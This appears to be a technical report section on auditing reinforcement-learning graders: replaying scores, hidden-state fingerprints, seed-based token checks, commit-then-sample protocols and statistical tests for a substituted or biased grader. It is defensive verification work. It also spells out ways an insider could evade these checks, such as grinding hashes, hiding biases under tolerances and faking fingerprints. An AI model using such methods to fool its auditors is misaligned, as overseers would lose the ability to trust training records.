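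A grader should be easier to replay exactly than a public chatbot. Its weights do not change, and the developer can run it on dedicated servers and always send it episodes in batches of the same size, such as 32.

### Replaying each kind of grader

A checking program should return exactly the same result when replayed. The main exceptions are tests with time limits, whose results can depend on how busy the machine is, and tests that use an outside service. The software can record the service's reply and supply it again during the replay. Alimoğlu (2026) takes this approach in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* and points out that the replay is consistent with the recorded reply but cannot confirm that the service sent it.

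A reward model reads the whole episode in one pass and writes no text, so rounding can shift its score slightly but cannot change an early word in a reply and thereby alter the rest. The closest available measurements come from embedding models, which also turn a text into numbers in one pass. In *Signed but Steerable* (2026), changing the batch size moved these numbers by up to about 0.0000001 at 32-bit precision and 0.0001 at 16-bit precision. With one form of 8-bit compression, the other texts in the batch could move them by as much as 0.03.

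These figures suggest that the tolerance depends heavily on precision, but they do not give a tolerance for reward models, whose scores have a different scale. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, a score between 1 and 2 cannot change by less than 0.0078. The developer can find the right tolerance by scoring a few thousand episodes repeatedly on different servers and at different batch sizes. Long episodes may need less tolerance. Cankaya found that batch size stopped affecting how a model read its input once the input exceeded about 4,000 tokens, and episodes in the example run average 10,000.

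An AI judge is the hardest grader to replay because one changed token can lead to a different reply and a different score. If the log contains the seed and the arithmetic is repeatable, the auditor can reproduce the reply exactly. Without a seed, the auditor can run the declared judge many times on the episode and see how unusual the logged score is. Suppose the judge scores an answer 7 in 60% of runs, 8 in 30%, 9 in 9% and 10 in 1%. A logged 10 would be unusual, but it wouldn't by itself show that a substitute graded the episode, because honest grading would produce about 24,600 tens if every judged episode in the example run had these odds.

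A matching score is stronger evidence when the grader can give many different scores. If a substitute agrees with the declared unit tests on 95% of programs, 95% of its scores will match on replay. But if the declared grader is a reward model and replay is exact to the last bit, a model with different weights would rarely produce the same raw 32-bit score, even when both scores round to 0.70. The developer should therefore log the score before any software rounds or rescales it.

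### Fingerprinting a model's internal state

An auditor can also compare the model's internal values. INTELLECT-2 required a proof for each generated sequence, made with TOPLOC, a method designed to detect whether a server had secretly changed its model, prompt or precision (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025, *TOPLOC*). The method uses the last hidden state, the list of thousands of numbers that a language model computes just before it chooses a token.

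For every 32 tokens, the server picks the 128 numbers in the hidden state with the largest absolute values. These are the most stable, since smaller numbers are more vulnerable to rounding and sometimes cancel to exactly zero. Storing each number with its position would take 768 bytes. TOPLOC instead finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value. Its 128 coefficients take 2 bytes each, and a number used to shorten the positions takes 2 more, so the proof is 258 bytes.

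To check the proof, the auditor runs the declared model over the finished text and finds its own 128 largest numbers. At each of their positions, the polynomial should give nearly the same value. TOPLOC compares the exponent, which gives a number's rough size, and then the mantissa, which holds its finer digits. In bf16, the proof passes if at least 90 of the 128 exponents match and, among those that do, the mantissas differ by no more than 10 on average, with a median of at most 8. (The paper's pseudocode treats 90 as a maximum number of mismatches, but its results make sense only if 90 is the minimum number of matches.)

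Ong and colleagues tested the method on several models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The method accepted every honest proof, including those made and checked on different chips, and rejected every proof from a different model. It also detected every altered prompt, even when the change was a short instruction to praise tacos, so it could detect an edit to a judge's prompt.

But the substitutes in these tests were easy to tell apart because they were separate models. An insider would be more likely to use a copy of the declared model with a little extra training. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Their version compresses the hidden state by multiplying it by a random matrix, then measures the distance between the server's result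 and the auditor's. It distinguished 4-bit copies from the originals almost perfectly using two tokens, and needed 25–75% less data than existing methods.

GRAIL, a project that trains models on machines belonging to outside contributors, uses smaller fingerprints. According to Templar Research's *grail-v0*, the software takes the 32 largest numbers in the hidden state and sorts each into one of 16 size ranges, keeping its sign. It then multiplies the results by random whole numbers between −127 and 127 and adds the products to get a 4-byte total called a sketch. A validator recomputes the sketch at 16 positions in the text and accepts a difference of up to 50 at early positions and more at later ones, because rounding errors build up.

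Templar Research calculates that someone guessing would pass at one position 0.16% of the time, and at all 16 about once in 2^148 attempts. The calculation assumes that all 121,921 possible sketches are equally likely, but sums of random terms cluster around zero, so someone who always answered 0 would pass at one position at least 1.3% of the time. Passing at all 16 would still take up to about 2^100 attempts. A more realistic threat is a similar model whose hidden states fall within the tolerance, and Templar Research gives no detection rates for that. It reports that false alarms are "essentially nonexistent", and imposes a ban of about two hours on any contributor who fails the check.

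### Checking a judge's reply with its seed

A perfect fingerprint doesn't prove that the declared AI judge generated the score, because somebody can write any text and run the declared model over it to obtain one. GRAIL's contributors did this by generating answers with a smaller model and using the correct one only to compute the hidden states. An insider could likewise write "Score: 10" by hand and run the declared judge over it.

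Karvonen and colleagues close the gap by checking how the model chose each token. A language model gives every possible next token a number, called a logit. In the sampling method used by vLLM and most other modern serving programs, the software adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the auditor can generate the same random numbers. For each token in the logged reply, the auditor computes

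gap = (ℓ_a + T × g_a) − (ℓ_c + T × g_c)

where a is the token the auditor's copy would have picked, c is the one in the log, ℓ is a token's logit, g is its random number and T is the temperature. The gap is 0 if the tokens are the same. A gap of 0.02 probably means that rounding tipped a near tie, while a gap of 6 means that the declared model would almost certainly have picked something else.

The auditor can check the logged reply by running the declared judge on it in one pass. This produces the logits at every position, so a mismatch at one token does not affect the comparison at the next. Checking the logged reply is far more practical than generating it again. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, but if 2% differ, regenerating a 500-token reply would produce identical text only about once in 24,000 attempts.

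Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on about a million tokens for each setup. With false alarms limited to at most 1%, about 300 tokens were enough to identify 4-bit copies almost perfectly, so a single 500-token reply from a judge could suffice. Compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits was harder to detect and typically took 1,000–5,000 tokens. For one model, the standard test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from several kinds of chip. It could detect the change when the auditor's hardware and software matched the server's.

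An auditor should check the tokens that state the score separately from the rest of the output. If an insider changes "7" to "10" and creates a gap of 6, averaging over 500 tokens reduces it to 0.012, which could be too small to distinguish from honest rounding errors. Similarly, when Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that affected 1% of tokens, they had to use statistics that emphasised rare, large gaps for the model with the most honest variation.

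Without a shared seed, an auditor can only check whether a reply is plausible for the declared judge. One such test compares each reply with about 100 fresh ones from the reference model, but its developers could not reliably detect 8-bit copies with it. Tests that average token probabilities take less compute but are easy to evade. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a compressed model's temperature so that its average resembled the uncompressed model's, which reduced detection by averaging nearly to chance, while the seed-based test still detected the compressed model.

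### Adapting the proofs to a grader that returns one number

These methods were designed for models that write text, and the published tests used chat models. A judge also writes text, so applying the methods to it would mainly require measuring how much it varies between honest runs and logging its seeds. TOPLOC proofs for the judge's replies in the example run would take up about 11 GB.

A reward model does not sample tokens, so the seed test cannot be applied to it. Fingerprints are more suitable, because a reward model usually computes its score from the hidden state at the end of the episode. One TOPLOC proof for each of the 4,096,000 episodes it scores would take about 1.1 GB in total, and sixteen GRAIL sketches per episode would take about a quarter of that. The developer would need to recalibrate the thresholds, since training a language model to output scores changes its hidden states.

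The fingerprint would not cover the small final layer that turns the hidden state into a score. An insider who changed only that layer could alter every score without changing any fingerprint, so the auditor has to compare the scores as well. An insider who controls the server could also run both graders, taking the fingerprint from the declared one and the score from the substitute. Fingerprints of reward models are therefore most useful for detecting accidents. For example, they could reveal that a server was running last month's weights even if its scores were within the tolerance.

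### Two projects that checked their contributors

INTELLECT-2 and GRAIL-v0 both used outside machines to generate episodes, but they checked rewards differently. In INTELLECT-2, those machines also ran the unit tests on the policy's programs. Jaghouar and colleagues checked each machine's TOPLOC proofs, which slowed generation by only about 1% to make. They also checked that the machine worked on its assigned problems, that answers did not stop early, and that the token probabilities looked like those of the correct model. The only listed check on a reported reward was that it fell within permitted bounds, so a machine that reported a 1 for a program that failed its tests would have passed.

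GRAIL-v0's validators recompute the reward for a sample of episodes and compare it with the one reported, which is the score replay that an auditor of graders needs. But the trainer uses each batch while the validators are still checking it, so false rewards from a trusted contributor could affect training for one window of about six minutes. Templar Research says this did not destabilise training in its experiments, but a run can stay stable while the policy learns something unwanted.

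Both projects are designed on the assumption that contributors may cheat but the central trainer is honest. At an AI developer, the insider may control the trainer, the graders and the software that checks them. An outside auditor could do the validators' job, but would also need evidence that the trainer used the scores the auditor had checked.

### How wide the tolerance should be

Alimoğlu's experiment shows that running the grader more times does not help if the tolerance is too wide. Alimoğlu stored a language model's answers to a set of questions. To check an answer, an auditor reran the model up to five times and used an embedding model to measure how far the new answers were in meaning from the stored one. The stored answer passed if the median distance was no more than 0.608, a threshold chosen on separate questions. On new questions, this threshold accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest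 answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions.

The check failed when the stored answer addressed the right question but was confidently false. With one rerun, 26 of 29 fabricated answers passed, and with five, 27 did. One that reversed the order of two Civil War battles had a distance of only 0.115. More reruns estimate the distance more precisely, but if a fabricated answer's true distance is below the threshold, they only make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion.

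Honest answers were typically only 0.088 apart, so a threshold of 0.608 was far too generous for most questions. Alimoğlu then set a separate threshold for each question, and accepted the stored answer if

median distance to the reruns ≤ mean(D) + SD(D)

where D is the set of distances between every pair of reruns and SD is their standard deviation. With five reruns, this caught 19 of the 29 fabrications and accepted all 15 honest answers. The best fixed threshold that also accepted all 15 caught nine. The new rule also caught 11 of 15 answers from an attacker who knew the rule and tried to evade it. These are small numbers from one artificial test, and with three reruns the rule wrongly rejected three of the 15 honest answers.

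A numerical score avoids part of this problem, because the distance between a 7 and a 10 does not depend on an embedding model. Using one tolerance for every episode is still dangerous. Suppose a judge, rerun five times, gives one episode a 7 every time and another 5, 6, 8, 6 and 7. A fixed tolerance of 2 points, wide enough for the second episode, would let a substitute raise the first episode's score from 7 to 9. Alimoğlu's rule gives the first episode a tolerance of 0 and the second 2.2.

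However, five reruns can underestimate how much an honest judge's scores vary. If the judge gives an episode 7 in 90% of runs and 8 in 10%, the rule rejects an honest 8 unless at least two of the five reruns also return 8, so about 9% of honest scores on such episodes would fail. The auditor should therefore respond to a failure by running the judge more times, not treat it as proof of tampering. If the seed was logged, the auditor can check the actual reply and mostly avoid the problem.

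### What a matching score is evidence of

A match means that the declared grader would have returned that score, or one close to it, for the logged input. It is weaker evidence that the declared grader did return it. If a substitute returned the declared grader's exact score on every episode, the identity part of the claim would be false, but training would produce the same policy because the update uses only the score. A substitute that matches on the replayed episodes could still score the others differently.

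A replay will also reproduce the score from an altered prompt if the log records that prompt, so the auditor has to check the logged input against the declared template first.

Differences within the tolerance can matter a great deal. Suppose the declared reward model gives all sixteen answers in a group exactly 0.700, and the auditor allows differences of 0.01. If a substitute adds 0.005 to the one answer that praises a certain politician, its score passes. But GRPO's rescaling gives that answer an advantage of +3.87, the same as if the substitute had added a whole point. In a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, adding 0.005 would change the advantage by only about 0.01.

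Ordinary rounding errors in a group with nearly equal scores are magnified just as much, but they should not consistently favour one politician. A developer can limit both effects by dropping groups whose scores differ by less than the grader's measured rounding error, or by using the version of GRPO without the division, which would leave the favoured answer with an advantage of 0.0047.

An AI judge has a wider range of plausible scores, which leaves more room for bias. If the declared judge might score an answer either 7 or 8, a substitute could give 8 to answers that help its beneficiary and 7 to the rest. Each score would look normal on its own, and only an average over many replayed episodes could reveal the bias.

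## How many episodes must be replayed, and when should they be chosen?

Replaying all 8,192,000 episodes of the example run would take about as much compute as grading them did. The auditor can instead replay a small random sample, provided that nobody who can alter the records knows beforehand which episodes are in it.

### Commit first, then draw the sample

Colorado audits its elections this way. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), counties that can export a record of each ballot must hash those records and upload them by the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die to generate a random number of at least 20 digits. (The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) reports that the 2025 audit used twenty dice, one per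 digit.) Software uses the number to select ballots, and a board nominated by the main parties compares each selected paper ballot with its record. Someone who falsifies a record before the upload cannot know whether that ballot will be selected, and cannot correct the record afterwards.

The same protocol for a training run has six steps:

1. At the end of a window, such as one day, the developer sends the auditor the Merkle root of all the records in it and the number of episodes.
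2. The auditor signs the root to confirm its arrival.
3. The two sides reveal a random seed that neither could predict or steer.
4. A public program turns the seed into a list of episode numbers.
5. The developer hands over those records, with the hashes that tie each one to the root.
6. The auditor checks each logged input against the declared template, reruns the declared grader on it and compares the scores.

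The number of episodes in step 1 should come from the servers that ran the policy, so that the draw can still include episodes left out of the grader's log. Colorado's counties likewise keep a list of ballots that is independent of the voting system.

### A seed that nobody can steer

An insider who knows the list in advance can defeat a sample of any size by using the declared grader on the listed episodes and the substitute on others. Learning the list after training but before the commitment works just as well, because the insider can then run the declared grader on the listed episodes and overwrite their logged scores. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), which covers companies that secretly serve a cheaper model than the one a customer paid for, also has the company commit before the customer asks to open anything. A company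 that cheats to save money gains little if it must also run the real model. An insider is not trying to save money, so this does not deter them, and keeping the sample secret matters even more.

The seed should not be computed from the committed root alone. Suppose 819 scores are false and a program picks 30,000 episodes by hashing the root. The draw would miss every false score about 5% of the time. An insider could change a harmless field in one record, which would change the root and therefore the draw. They could repeat this until the draw missed every false score, which would take 20 attempts on average. A computer could finish that in seconds.

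Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, prevent this by having the auditor sign the finished chain of hashes before anyone opens the seed. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, suggest using a value that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a public blockchain.

The auditor should not be able to influence which episodes are drawn either. A corrupt auditor could avoid the false scores, and a curious one could pick the developer's most valuable prompts. To prevent this, the auditor can publish the hash of a secret number before the window closes. After the commitment, the auditor reveals the number, and the program combines it with a public random value such as a dice roll. The published hash prevents the auditor from changing the number, and neither side controls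 the dice.

### Records the developer cannot produce

If the developer cannot produce a record by a fixed deadline, the auditor must count it as a failed replay. If the auditor skipped missing records and drew replacements, an insider could delete all 819 false records and pass every time.

Other systems also treat missing evidence as a failure. Alimoğlu withheld the stored output, the input or the checking policy, with five trials for each. The protocol returned "unavailable" every time, which has the same consequence as a mismatch. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes training environments that sign each command an AI agent runs and compute the reward only from the signed record. An episode with no valid record receives a reward of 0.

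The rule is harsh on honest developers because, as Alimoğlu notes, the auditor usually cannot distinguish a refusal from a lost disk or a network fault. But an auditor looking for 819 false scores cannot excuse 819 lost records, since those records might hold the false scores. Storing the whole log costs about $7 a month, so the developer can afford to keep several copies.

### How many replays

Suppose first that replay always exposes a substituted score and never raises a false alarm. A randomly chosen episode has a probability of 1 − ε of having an honest score, so the probability that all n replayed episodes have honest scores is (1 − ε)^n. The auditor therefore catches at least one substitution with probability

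1 − (1 − ε)^n

Setting this to 95% gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − ε) is about −ε when ε is small, the auditor needs roughly 3/ε replays.

| Substitution rate | Affected episodes in the example run | Replays for a 95% chance of catching one | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 655,360 | 36 | 0.0004% |
| 1.5% | 122,880 | 199 | 0.002% |
| 1% | 81,920 | 299 | 0.004% |
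| 0.1% | 8,192 | 2,995 | 0.04% |
| 0.01% | 819 | 29,956 | 0.37% |

The 8% and 1.5% rows match the rates at which Anthropic's and OpenAI's graders received private reasoning. The 100 samples that Redwood Research proposed would have had a 99.98% chance of including at least one of Anthropic's affected episodes. The auditor would have found the fault by comparing the logged input with the template in step 6, not by rerunning the grader.

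The formula allows the same episode to come up twice. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on detecting tampering in compressed models, gives the exact version for a sample without repeats. If m of N episodes have false scores, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The difference is negligible in the table but matters when false scores are very rare. With a single false score, the probability is n/N, so the auditor would have to replay 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of finding it.

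Nguyen and colleagues tested the simple formula on small neural networks. They faked part of a training record, then reran ten randomly chosen stretches of it. When 10% of the record was fake, at most 35% of the fakes should have passed according to the formula, but between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of network. The worst result was 22 passes out of 45. In 21 of those, the ten stretches missed the fake part by chance. In the other, they included a partly fake stretch that was 70% genuine, and its error of 0.58 was within the tolerance of 0.65. The formula correctly gives the chance of missing the fake part, but it assumes that every fake stretch chosen will fail the check.

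A clean audit puts an upper limit on ε. If 3,000 replays all match, the auditor can rule out an ε above 0.1% with 95% confidence. No sample can show that ε is zero, so replay can support the completeness part of the claim only up to a stated rate.

Whether 95% is enough depends on what happens to someone who is caught. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes spot checks for companies that train models for paying customers, argues that even a modest chance of detection deters cheating because a single detection permanently destroys the customer's trust. This is persuasive for a company with a reputation to lose, but an insider may expect the mismatch to look like a fault or to be hard to trace to a person, and could try again in the next run. At a 5% chance of escaping, one attempt in 20 would succeed. Stricter targets are practical because the number of replays grows only logarithmically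 as the accepted risk shrinks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use 4,605 samples to detect a 1% deviation, leaving a one in 10^20 chance of missing it.

### When honest scores fail to match

Real replays produce some false mismatches and miss substitutes whose scores fall within the tolerance. Suppose 0.5% of honest scores fail to match and replay exposes nine substitutions in ten. In 3,000 replays, honest grading alone would produce about 15 mismatches. If ε is 1%, the expected number is

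3,000 × (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 42

The auditor can easily tell honest grading from the substitute. An alarm set at 26 mismatches would go off about 0.6% of the time with honest grading and more than 99% of the time with the substitute.

At ε = 0.1%, the expected number of mismatches is just under 18, and the alarm would go off only about 4% of the time. With perfect replay, the same 3,000 episodes would have given a 95% chance of detection. To get back to 95% by counting mismatches, with a 1% risk of a false alarm, the auditor would need about 105,000 replays. At ε = 0.01%, the auditor would need about 9.9 million, more than the run contains. The required number grows with 1/ε², instead of 1/ε as with perfect replay, because the auditor has to detect a small excess above the random variation in honest mismatches.

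The auditor also has to know the honest mismatch rate very precisely. If it were 0.51% instead of 0.50%, the extra mismatches would look like a substitution rate of about 0.01%. Karvonen and colleagues estimate honest variation by running the declared model on trusted hardware, but somebody has to decide which setups count as honest. They left one serving program out of their main comparison because its ordinary deviations were as large as those caused by compressing the model's working memory. An insider who helped choose the calibration runs could include noisy ones so that a substitute's mismatches would pass as honest variation, so the auditor should do the calibration.

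Explaining each mismatch is much better than counting them. The auditor can run a tolerant replay that takes little compute on the whole sample, then recreate the exact batch size, software and chip arithmetic for the episodes that fail. Cankaya's bit-for-bit reproduction suggests that nearly all honest mismatches would then disappear, so any substitution would stand out. The auditor would again need roughly 3/ε episodes, or slightly more because replay exposes only nine substitutions in ten. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made a similar adjustment in an early calculation of how many AI chips inspectors should sample to catch a forbidden training run. An inspection succeeds only if the chip took part in the run and kept a copy of the model's weights, so Shavit multiplied the two probabilities.

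At ε = 0.01%, this approach needs about 33,300 replays. They would produce roughly 170 mismatches, about three of them real. Investigating every mismatch would take one person about 28 hours, at ten minutes each.

### Biases smaller than the tolerance

A substitute that changes each score only slightly may cause no mismatches at all, but the average difference between logged and replayed scores can reveal it. If the substitute adds δ to every score, and honest differences between a logged and a replayed score average zero with standard deviation σ, the average over n replays lies

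z = δ × √n / σ

standard errors above zero. For a shift of 0.005, noise of 0.05 and 3,000 replays, z is about 5.5, which chance would almost never produce.

If the substitute shifts only 1% of scores, the average shift is 0.00005 and z falls to about 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Raising z back to 5.5 would take 10,000 times as many replays, or 30 million. Averaging over the whole run therefore works for a bias that affects most episodes but is impractical for one that affects only a few.

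Averaging over a suspect subject can still reveal a substitute grader. If the substitute adds 0.005 to all 8,192 scores on one politician and the auditor replays all of them, z is about 9. But a substitute that raises the scores of answers praising the politician and lowers those of critical answers could leave the subject's average unchanged, so the auditor should average the two kinds of answer separately. If the auditor can replay the grader bit for bit, σ is zero and replaying a single shifted score is enough to detect the substitute.

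### Which episodes to draw

A uniform sample gives every episode the same chance of selection, so the insider cannot put false scores where they are less likely to be checked. But it is inefficient when the false scores are concentrated in one subject. If all 819 false scores are on a subject with 8,192 episodes, 3,000 uniform replays would include about three episodes on that subject and would catch a false score 26% of the time. An auditor who suspected that subject could replay 29 of its episodes and catch a false score 95% of the time.

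*Trusting What You Cannot See* reports a similar gain from checking only the part of a training record that an attack must affect. An earlier attack used 1,401 poisoned examples, which would affect at least 22 of the record's input blocks, where data enters the model. Checking a random 10% of the input blocks would detect the attack 90% of the time.

Another way to divide the run is by training phase. If the insider puts all 819 false scores in the last 100 steps, where later training cannot undo their effects, about 1,500 replays from those steps would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. A uniform sample of the whole run would need 30,000 replays for the same chance.

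Sampling by server mainly helps catch brief faults. Each of the eight reward model servers handles 6.25% of the run's episodes, so even a small uniform sample would catch a server that used the wrong weights throughout. If the fault lasted only one step, it would affect 256 episodes, and 30,000 uniform replays would include one of them only about 61% of the time. Replaying one episode per server per step takes 16,000 replays and always includes an affected episode.

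Targeting can fail if the auditor suspects the wrong subject, so every audit should also include a uniform sample. It can also fail if the insider knows which subjects the auditor will target, because they can choose another. The auditor should therefore keep the target subjects secret until after the commitment, unlike Colorado, which publishes the contests it will audit about a week before counties upload their records. The auditor should also find the relevant episodes by searching the committed text rather than relying on the developer's topic labels, which an insider could have changed.

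The auditor should draw episodes one at a time, even though GRPO scores them in groups of sixteen. Drawing whole groups would let the auditor recompute the advantage of every episode drawn, but it is more likely to miss false scores that are clustered together. If the 819 false scores fill about 51 whole groups, replaying 1,875 random groups (30,000 episodes) has only a 17% chance of including a false one, compared with 95% for 30,000 episodes drawn individually. The auditor can always request the rest of a group after finding a mismatch.

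### During the run or after it?

Choosing and replaying episodes only after training ends gives the insider the least information. *Trusting What You Cannot See* recommends this where possible, because someone who watches the checks during a run can learn how often they happen and which parts of the run they cover most, then tamper elsewhere.

A similar problem arises if the auditor fixes the number of checks for the whole run and reveals the choices as training proceeds. Nguyen and colleagues point out that once the last check has appeared, the rest of the run can be faked safely. With k uniform draws, the part after the last one averages 1/(k + 1) of the run, which is 9% for their ten draws and less than one step of the example run for 3,000. But a small targeted sample is still vulnerable, since 29 draws on the sensitive subject would leave about 273 of its episodes after the last one.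 Nguyen and colleagues propose choosing each item independently with a fixed probability, so that earlier draws reveal nothing about later ones.

Checking during the run lets the developer repair a fault found on the first day before it affects the rest of training. Anthropic's larger error affected several models. Checking before training starts can't adequately replace this because, as Redwood Research notes, the developer may not yet have a representative sample of its training environments.

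An audit of the example run could combine both approaches. At ten minutes per step, the run lasts about two weeks. The developer could commit to each day's records at midnight, and the auditor could then replay a uniform sample of about 2,150 episodes from that day, for a total of 30,000 over the run. The insider would learn nothing useful from the results, because the auditor draws a new sample at the same rate every day. The auditor could save the targeted samples for the end, when the insider can no longer react to them. For this, the developer must keep all the records, and a working copy of each grader's software, until the audit ends.

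The plan should also state in advance what happens after a failure. In Colorado, if the first sample of ballots does not meet the limit on the risk of confirming a wrong result, officials keep drawing more until the sample meets it or they have counted every ballot by hand. An auditor could similarly expand the sample for the affected server, subject or day. Without a rule fixed beforehand, the auditor could keep drawing episodes until the mismatch rate looked acceptable.

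### What replay costs

If every episode takes the same compute to grade, 3,000 replays use 0.04% of the run's grading compute and 30,000 use 0.37%. To catch at least one of m false scores, the auditor must replay about 3/m of the run, regardless of its length. For 819 false scores, that is 0.37% of the episodes, whether the run has eight million or eighty million.

Karvonen and colleagues note that a model often processes existing text three to five times faster than it writes new text, so checking a judge's logged reply with its seed takes less compute than generating it did. If the judge has no logged seed and the auditor runs it five times per episode, the total for 30,000 replays rises to about 0.8% of grading compute.

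The absolute cost is also small. Suppose each of the 30,000 episodes has 10,000 tokens and all are replayed through a 70-billion-parameter grader. Reading them takes about 4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, or roughly 30 hours on one NVIDIA H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. At $2 an hour, that is about $60. Building a reliable copy of the grading system and investigating the mismatches would cost far more.

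Checking programs may take little enough compute to rerun on every episode. Ghosh's rewards are a fixed function of a signed record, so anyone with the record can recompute them without running an AI model. Sampling episodes is still necessary when the grader uses unit tests that need a large repository or run for many minutes.

### Who runs the replay

The person or team under suspicion must not control the replay, or they could make it return the logged score every time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate verification server that reruns a model's logged outputs to detect an attacker smuggling out its weights. A developer's security team could run a similar server for graders, unless the suspect is an executive who can overrule the team. Similarly, Colorado generally bars county clerks' staff, and anyone who helped resolve disputed ballots,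 from its election audit boards.

An outside auditor would ideally run the graders on its own machines, but developers have good reasons to refuse. The auditor would need the graders' weights, the judge's prompts and the sampled episodes. Thirty thousand episodes contain about 300 million tokens written by an unreleased model, and a competitor could use those tokens to train its own model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the same problem between governments. It suggests rerunning part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust. Ideally, the data centre would report only whether the declaration was correct. Both sides would have to believe that it did not leak information, which might require new hardware or very strict security.

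For a single developer, it is more practical for the auditor to set up a machine on the developer's premises and for the developer to disconnect it from outside networks. The auditor can verify the grader's hash, run the replay and leave with only the counts, the average differences and a list of failed episode numbers. The machine should receive the inputs without the logged scores, so that tampered software cannot copy those scores. The auditor can compare the replayed and logged scores afterwards on a second machine.

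Secrecy limits what the auditor can investigate. An auditor who sees only "correct" or "incorrect" can't tell whether the mismatches all came from one server or favoured one politician. Someone also has to read the failed episodes to find out why they failed, and search the texts to find episodes on sensitive subjects. The developer could allow a few named auditors to do this on site without taking copies.

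The auditor must also check that the records come from the right run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns of "gluing" attacks, in which a developer presents pieces of different training workloads as parts of one. For example, if the released model was trained on other scores in a second run, an insider could supply the log of an honest run instead, and every replay would match that log.

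## Can a substitute grader be detected from the logged scores alone?

Replay needs a working copy of the declared grader, which some developers will not let an outsider use. An auditor who has only the episodes and their scores can still look for patterns that the declared grader would be unlikely to produce. These tests take so little computing that the auditor can run them on all 8,192,000 scores instead of a sample.

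### Patterns to look for

| Pattern in the log | What a substitute might do to it | Honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the score distribution | Raise the average or widen the spread | The policy improved |
| Set of values that occur | Return 7.5 where the declared judge gives whole numbers | An update changed the rounding |
| Relation to length, topic or task | Add a bonus for one subject | The policy is better at that subject |
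| Agreement between near-identical episodes | Pass one copy of a program and fail another | The program ran close to a time limit |
| Response times | Answer too quickly for the length of the episode | The server was idle |
| Changes at one step or server | Make scores jump when it takes over | An outage or a planned upgrade |

The quickest check is to look for values that the declared grader could not have produced, because a single one reveals a substitute. A reward model that returns its scores in bf16 has only 128 possible values from 1 up to 2, so a substitute that computes in 32 bits would nearly always produce a value that bf16 cannot represent. A value that occurs too often is also suspicious. Thousands of reward model scores of exactly 0 would suggest a default like the one in *Code-A1*, but the same zeros among unit test results would look like ordinary failures.

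Response times can expose stored answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 AI models for random numbers, colours and the like, and looked for cases where a service always gave the same answer and responded unusually fast. Of 2,040 cases with a single repeated answer, only 14 were also unusually fast, and ordinary variation in load could explain those.

An insider who knows about these checks can round the substitute's scores and delay its replies. The checks are therefore better at detecting accidental substitution than deliberate tampering.

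### Comparing servers and steps

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of scores could plausibly come from the same source. The auditor computes the gap between the two averages, then shuffles the scores between the sets many times, recomputing the gap each time. If only 3 shuffles in 1,000 produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003 and chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

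The test works well on the earlier example of a server that restarts with last month's weights. Each of the eight reward model servers scores about 256 episodes per step. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the stale server's scores are half a point too high. The difference between its average and the other seven servers' average has a standard error of √(1/256 + 1/1,792), or about 0.067 points. The half-point gap is therefore about 7.5 standard errors, so the auditor could find the fault after one step. Of the 16,000 such comparisons in the whole run, about 43 would exceed three standard errors by chance. An alarm threshold of five standard errors would avoid nearly all false alarms and still catch the stale server.

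This calculation assumes that the router spreads the sixteen answers to each prompt across the servers. If it sends all sixteen to the same server, that server's 256 episodes come from only 16 prompts, which may be easier than the prompts sent to other servers. In the worst case, where all the variation in scores is between prompts, the gap is 1.9 standard errors and the auditor would need seven or eight steps of data.

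A change-point test checks whether the scores shifted during the run. The auditor compares the average score before and after every step, measures the gap in standard errors, and reports the step with the largest gap. The alarm threshold has to be higher than for a single comparison because the test makes 1,999 comparisons, one for each step it considers.

### How small a share can the scores reveal?

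*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) states the general problem. Here, the auditor has to decide whether all the scores come from F, the distribution of the declared grader's scores, or from a mixture, (1 − ε)F + εG, where G is the distribution of the substitute's scores.

Suppose the auditor knows the average and the standard deviation, σ, of honest scores, and the substitute shifts every score it supplies by δ. The overall average then shifts by εδ. By the formula used earlier for replayed scores, with n independent scores this is a shift of

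z ≈ εδ√n / σ

standard errors. For the example run, √n is about 2,862. The table assumes that the auditor has put the scores of all three graders on a common scale.

| Substitution rate | False scores | z if δ = σ | Shift needed for z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81,920 | 29 | 0.1σ |
| 0.1% | 8,192 | 2.9 | 1.05σ |
| 0.01% | 819 | 0.3 | 10.5σ |

If a substitute grader scored 0.01% of episodes, a shift of one standard deviation in those scores would reach z = 3 only in a run of about 900 million episodes. These figures overstate how easy detection is, because answers to the same prompt tend to get similar scores. If all sixteen answers to a prompt always got the same score, the run would contain only 512,000 independent scores, and z for a substitute that scored 1% of episodes would fall from 29 to about 7.

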